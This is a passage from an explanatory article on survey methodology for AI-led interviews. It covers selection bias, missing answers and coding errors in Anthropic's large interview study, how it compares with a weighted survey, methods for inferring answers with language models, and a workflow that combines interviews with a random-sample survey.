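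In this example, the designer can fix the count by using only the people the interviewer asked. Of those, 54% mention monitoring, and dividing by 0.9 gives the correct 60%. But an adaptive interviewer asks about monitoring when an earlier answer suggests that the person might care, so the people it asks aren't a random sample. Suppose it asks 70% of those who worry and 20% of those who don't, which is still half of the workforce. Now 76% of the people it asks mention monitoring, and the same correction gives 84%.

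To avoid both errors, the software should record whether each person raised a concern, denied it or was never asked about it. It can also pick a random fifth of the participants and ask them about monitoring at the end, whatever they said earlier. In 1,000 interviews, that produces about 200 comparable answers, enough for an estimate within 7 percentage points. The interview may have changed people's minds by then, so a survey of people who haven't been interviewed is better.

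### Anthropic's interview programme

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has run the largest AI-led interview study so far. Anthropic describes its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, as working in three stages:

1. **Planning.** Researchers set the study's goals. Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it.
2. **Interviewing.** Claude talks to each participant in their own language and adapts its follow-ups to the answers.
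3. **Analysis.** The tool compares the transcripts with the plan, looks for common themes and picks out quotations. Researchers check the interpretation.

Anthropic (2025) first tried this with 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdwork platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Each had a 10 to 15 minute text conversation with the interviewer about using AI at work. The planning instructions contained the researchers' hypotheses about each group. This helps keep interviews on topic but could also lead the interviewer to ask more about what the researchers already expected.

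Trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the scientists' interviews, while cost came up in fewer than 10%. Cost may limit more scientists than that, since some may have had no reason to mention money in a short conversation about their research.

Participants' accounts also differed from Anthropic's usage data. In the interviews, 65% of people said AI mainly helped them do tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. In Claude conversations, the AI helped people with 47% of tasks and did 49% for them. Anthropic suggests that people may polish Claude's work after the chat ends, or see their use as more collaborative than it is. The interview figure is also a share of people, while the usage figures are shares of tasks. Anthropic published the trial's transcripts, so other researchers can redo the interview count.

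The main study followed in December 2025. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries gave interviews in 70 languages during one week. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted, and The Next Web considers that plausible in *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*.

Everyone was asked the same core questions, including what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how its development could go against what they valued. Claude chose the follow-up questions. Other Claude-based programs then sorted each person's main wish into one category and their concerns into as many as applied. The most common wish (18.8%) was "professional excellence", meaning that AI would take over routine work so people could do more meaningful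 tasks. The most common concerns were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and human autonomy (21.9%).

The core questions make these interviews easier to compare than free conversations, but the follow-ups still affect the counts. Many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what they hoped it would give them, some said more time with their families, which put them under "time freedom" (11.1%) instead. The ranking of wishes depends partly on how often and how persistently the interviewer asked that follow-up. This is hard for outsiders to check because, as Social Science Space pointed out in May 2026, Anthropic hadn't specified the prompts or hypotheses behind the study's follow-ups.

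The counts also depend on which part of the interview the researchers analyze. Unreliability came up in 27% of answers to the question about concerns. When the programs searched the whole conversation for people who said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, they found it in 37% of interviews.

The same doubt applies to links between answers. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic argues that the interview's structure can't fully explain such links, because it would have made them equally strong on every topic, whereas the ratios ranged from 1.6 to 3.0. But the interviewer chose its follow-ups topic by topic, so it may have been more likely to ask about dependence after hearing about emotional support than to ask about layoffs after hearing about a new business.

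### When most people didn't give an answer

Missing answers matter most when researchers use interviews to study something the interviewer didn't ask about directly. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used Claude to rate how much more productive each participant had become. About 3% reported no gain or a loss and 42% gave no clear indication, which leaves 55% who reported a gain. That is 95% of the people who gave a clear indication, but the true share of all participants who gained could be anywhere from 55% to 97%, depending on the people who didn't say.

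Only about a quarter of the interviews indicated who benefited from the extra productivity. In 10% of those, participants said that employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. That is about 2.5% of all participants, and nobody knows what the other three quarters would have said. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures depend on what respondents "happen to mention" and recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys.

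Sorting the answers by machine adds errors. Suppose a program catches 80% of the people who express a concern and wrongly attributes it to 5% of the others. If 40% of people express one concern and 5% express another, the program will report 35% and 8.75%, making the first concern appear four times as common as the second instead of eight times.

Researchers can estimate these error rates by having people code some of the answers too. The Pew Research Center built a set of 1,200 human-coded answers, compared GPT-4o's codes with them, and revised its prompt until the two agreed well enough. Researchers who do this should test the final prompt on new answers, because their revisions fitted it to the old ones.

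### Why 80,508 volunteers don't represent the public

A random sample of 80,508 people would give percentages accurate to within about 0.35 points, but that margin accounts only for chance in who is selected. Suppose 60% of the public has a concern, and people who have it are half as likely to use Claude as people who don't. Then 43% of Claude users will have the concern. Interviewing ten million of them would still give 43%, while a random sample of 1,000 people from the public would usually come within 3 points of 60%.

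Anthropic invited only existing users, so participants had found Claude useful enough to keep using it. About 29% of them were in North America, which has roughly 5% of the world's population, and about 2% were in sub-Saharan Africa, which has around 15%. People in sub-Saharan Africa were more than twice as likely as North Americans to express no concerns about AI (18% compared with 8%), so the global averages depend on the share of participants from each region. Researchers could reweight the regions, but they still wouldn't know what people who don't use Claude think.

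The same limit applies to Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), which covered about 2,000 Claude users. It found that their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The link could be different among people who tried Claude and gave it up.

Anthropic has also run a fixed survey, the Public Record, whose first results cover 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who don't use AI (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov recruited them from its online panel in November and December 2025, and the results are weighted to match the population by state, age, gender, education and race. Respondents rated how much each item on a list of 20 possible harms worried them. The next table compares their answers with those from the interviews.

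| Concern | Claude users who raised it in an interview | Americans who said it worried them |
|---|---|---|
| **Jobs** | 22% (25% in North America) | 64% |
| **People losing the ability to think for themselves** | 16% | 56% |
| **Misinformation** | 14% | 52% |

Differences between the two populations explain some of the gap. In the survey, 70% of people who don't use AI worried about jobs, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. But even 54% is more than twice the figure for the North American interviews, so most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers asked. It's easier to recognise a worry on a list than to think of it unprompted, and the survey counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The interviews miss people who would have agreed if asked, and the survey includes people who may not have thought about the issue or care much about it.

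The results on hopes differ even more. When Americans chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. In the interviews, only 9.4% of people had a main wish that was for society, and that group included other wishes besides curing disease. Again, some of the difference comes from the format, since the survey allowed three choices and each interview was sorted by a single wish. The magic-wand question also asked what AI would do "for you", and people answered for themselves. A company that relied on the interviews alone could badly underestimate how much the public wants medical research.

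The survey has weaknesses too. People volunteer for online panels, and weighting corrects only for the characteristics it includes. Respondents could also choose only from a list of hopes and harms written in advance.

### Choosing whom to ask

If a company can't ask everyone everything, it could choose the most informative people as well as the most informative questions, and infer the remaining answers. *Whom to Query for What* tests a system that does this in rounds:

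1. A language model estimates how much each question would reveal about every member of the group, and the system picks the question with the highest total.
2. The system sorts people into clusters that are likely to answer alike and asks the most central person in each.
3. A neural network infers everyone else's answers from their demographics and from the answers of similar people.
4. The system adds the real and inferred answers to its record and chooses the next question.

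The researchers trained it on survey answers from the American South and tested it by replaying answers from the West. On questions from a large election survey, with 10% of people asked in each round, it was 17.1% more accurate than the best alternative after one question and 12.6% more accurate after four. These gains are relative, so a 12.6% increase would raise an accuracy of 65%, for example, to about 73%.

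The average doesn't show how results differ for unusual people. The next table shows accuracy on the election survey after four rounds, for everybody and for the 5% whose own answers improved the predictions most.

| Whom the system asked | Accuracy for everyone | Accuracy for the 5% hardest to infer |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 76.0% | 42.0% |
| **Half the group, picked at random** | 79.3% | 72.0% |
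| **Half the group, picked by the system** | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| **Everybody** | 80.6% | 90.9% |

Inferring every answer instead of asking lowered accuracy by less than 5 points overall, but by 49 points for the hardest 5% of people. Each question had only two possible answers, so the system did worse for these people than random guessing. The researchers selected them because asking them helped so much, which probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Still, interviews are meant to identify these people. The woman with the shared tablet may be just like her neighbours in age, income and politics, and a system that fills in her answers from theirs will wrongly predict that she doesn't mind a diagnosis appearing on the screen.

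The system partly makes up for this, since choosing whom to ask helped the hardest cases far more than the average person. But it may never ask the question that would be most informative about them. Suppose a question about shared tablets would yield 0.9 bits of information about 5% of people and nothing about the rest. That averages 0.045 bits per person, so the system would first choose a question that yields 0.1 bits about everyone. The paper's proof that the system comes reasonably close to the best sequence of questions also assumes that no question is informative only about a tiny part of the group.

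A company that uses such a system should store inferred answers separately from the answers people gave. It should also ask a few randomly chosen people every question, so it can measure how often its inferences are wrong and for which people.

### What a real answer is worth

An estimate for a whole group doesn't need the right answer for each person, only the right percentages. Language models can guess those without any interviews. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how many real people such a guess can replace. They define a model's worth as

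$$r=\frac{V}{G}$$

where $G$ is the model's average squared error and $V$ is the average squared error from asking one randomly chosen person. Suppose the public is split 60 to 40 on a question. Then $V$ is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the model guesses 70 to 30, it is wrong by 0.1 on each option, so $G$ is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A model that was typically this far off would be worth 0.48 ÷ 0.02 = 24 people.

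On 961 questions from established surveys, sixteen models were each worth between 6 and 23 people. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, they were each worth between 7 and 49. A sample of $n$ people and a model worth $r$ people are together worth $n+r$ people if researchers weight them correctly. A model worth 23 people therefore more than triples the value of 10 interviews, but adds only about 2% to a survey of 1,000.

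Combining models barely helps, because they make the same mistakes. On the established surveys, all sixteen together were as informative as 25 people, compared with 23 for the best one alone. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is no sign that they are right.

Real answers improved the model's estimates much more than adding other models did. On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates alone were as informative as answers from 31 people. Adding twelve other models raised this number by 1.5, while showing Claude the real results for half of the poll's questions raised it to about 51. The gain was largest for subgroups such as young voters. When Claude was given the real result for the whole population, its estimates for each subgroup were as informative as answers from 163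 members of that group, up from 27.

These figures are averages, and a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error on the established surveys. On surveys covering Africa, Latin America and a wide range of other countries, even that model was only as accurate as a survey of 13 to 17 people. A company that asks about something new, such as break reminders in its own offices, can't assume that a model will do as well as it does on national politics.

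Bang and colleagues also compared two ways of using 50 interviews per question, and found it better to ask fewer people every question than to leave some questions entirely to a model. Asking 50 people every question and combining the results with the model's guesses was worth 81 people. Asking 100 people half of the questions and having the model infer the other half from their answers was worth 72.

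### Interviews, then a survey, then more interviews

A company can use adaptive interviews to find out what matters to people and a fixed survey to count how many people it matters to. For Joanna's employer, this could work as follows:

1. **Interview a varied group.** The interviewer talks to perhaps 50 employees from different jobs, shifts and departments, including some who avoid the assistant. The company stops when further interviews rarely add a new consideration, or when each one costs too much to find.
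2. **Write the survey.** Researchers merge duplicates and turn each remaining consideration into a question, using the employees' own words where they can.
3. **Survey a random sample.** About 1,000 employees who weren't interviewed answer an open question first and then the fixed ones. Each fixed question includes "this doesn't worry me" and "I've never thought about it", so that indifference and silence look different in the results.
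4. **Count the answers.** Researchers weight the sample to match the workforce and report how many people didn't respond. They use a model's estimates only for groups too small to survey well, and label them as estimates.
5. **Interview people whose answers the survey can't explain.** These might be people who wrote in a concern that wasn't on the list, or who gave two answers that seem to conflict.
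6. **Survey again if necessary.** If the second round turns up a new consideration, the company puts it to another random sample. It doesn't add the second-round interviews to its percentages, because it chose those people for their unusual answers.

If the survey is too long, each person can answer a random half of the fixed questions. Every question then gets about 500 answers, enough for an estimate within 4.4 percentage points. A random draw determines which answers are missing, regardless of what the person said earlier, so researchers can ignore the gaps when they calculate the percentages.

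Interviews can shape a survey's questions only if they come first. Chopra and Haaland interviewed people, then surveyed others about a belief the interviews had suggested. Anthropic has run both a large interview study and a large survey, but the survey began on 1 November 2025 and the 80,508 interviews took place in December, too late to shape the survey's lists of hopes and harms.

The second round of interviews can explain survey answers that seem to conflict, though a company that already has its percentages could easily skip it. Suppose the survey shows that 55% of employees want break reminders, 60% don't want the assistant to track their typing, and 25% gave both answers. If the company interviews 20 people from this last group, it may learn that they were picturing a timer that goes off for everyone once an hour, which wouldn't need to track anybody and which Joanna might accept too.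 Without those interviews, the company might conclude that they hadn't understood how the reminders work.
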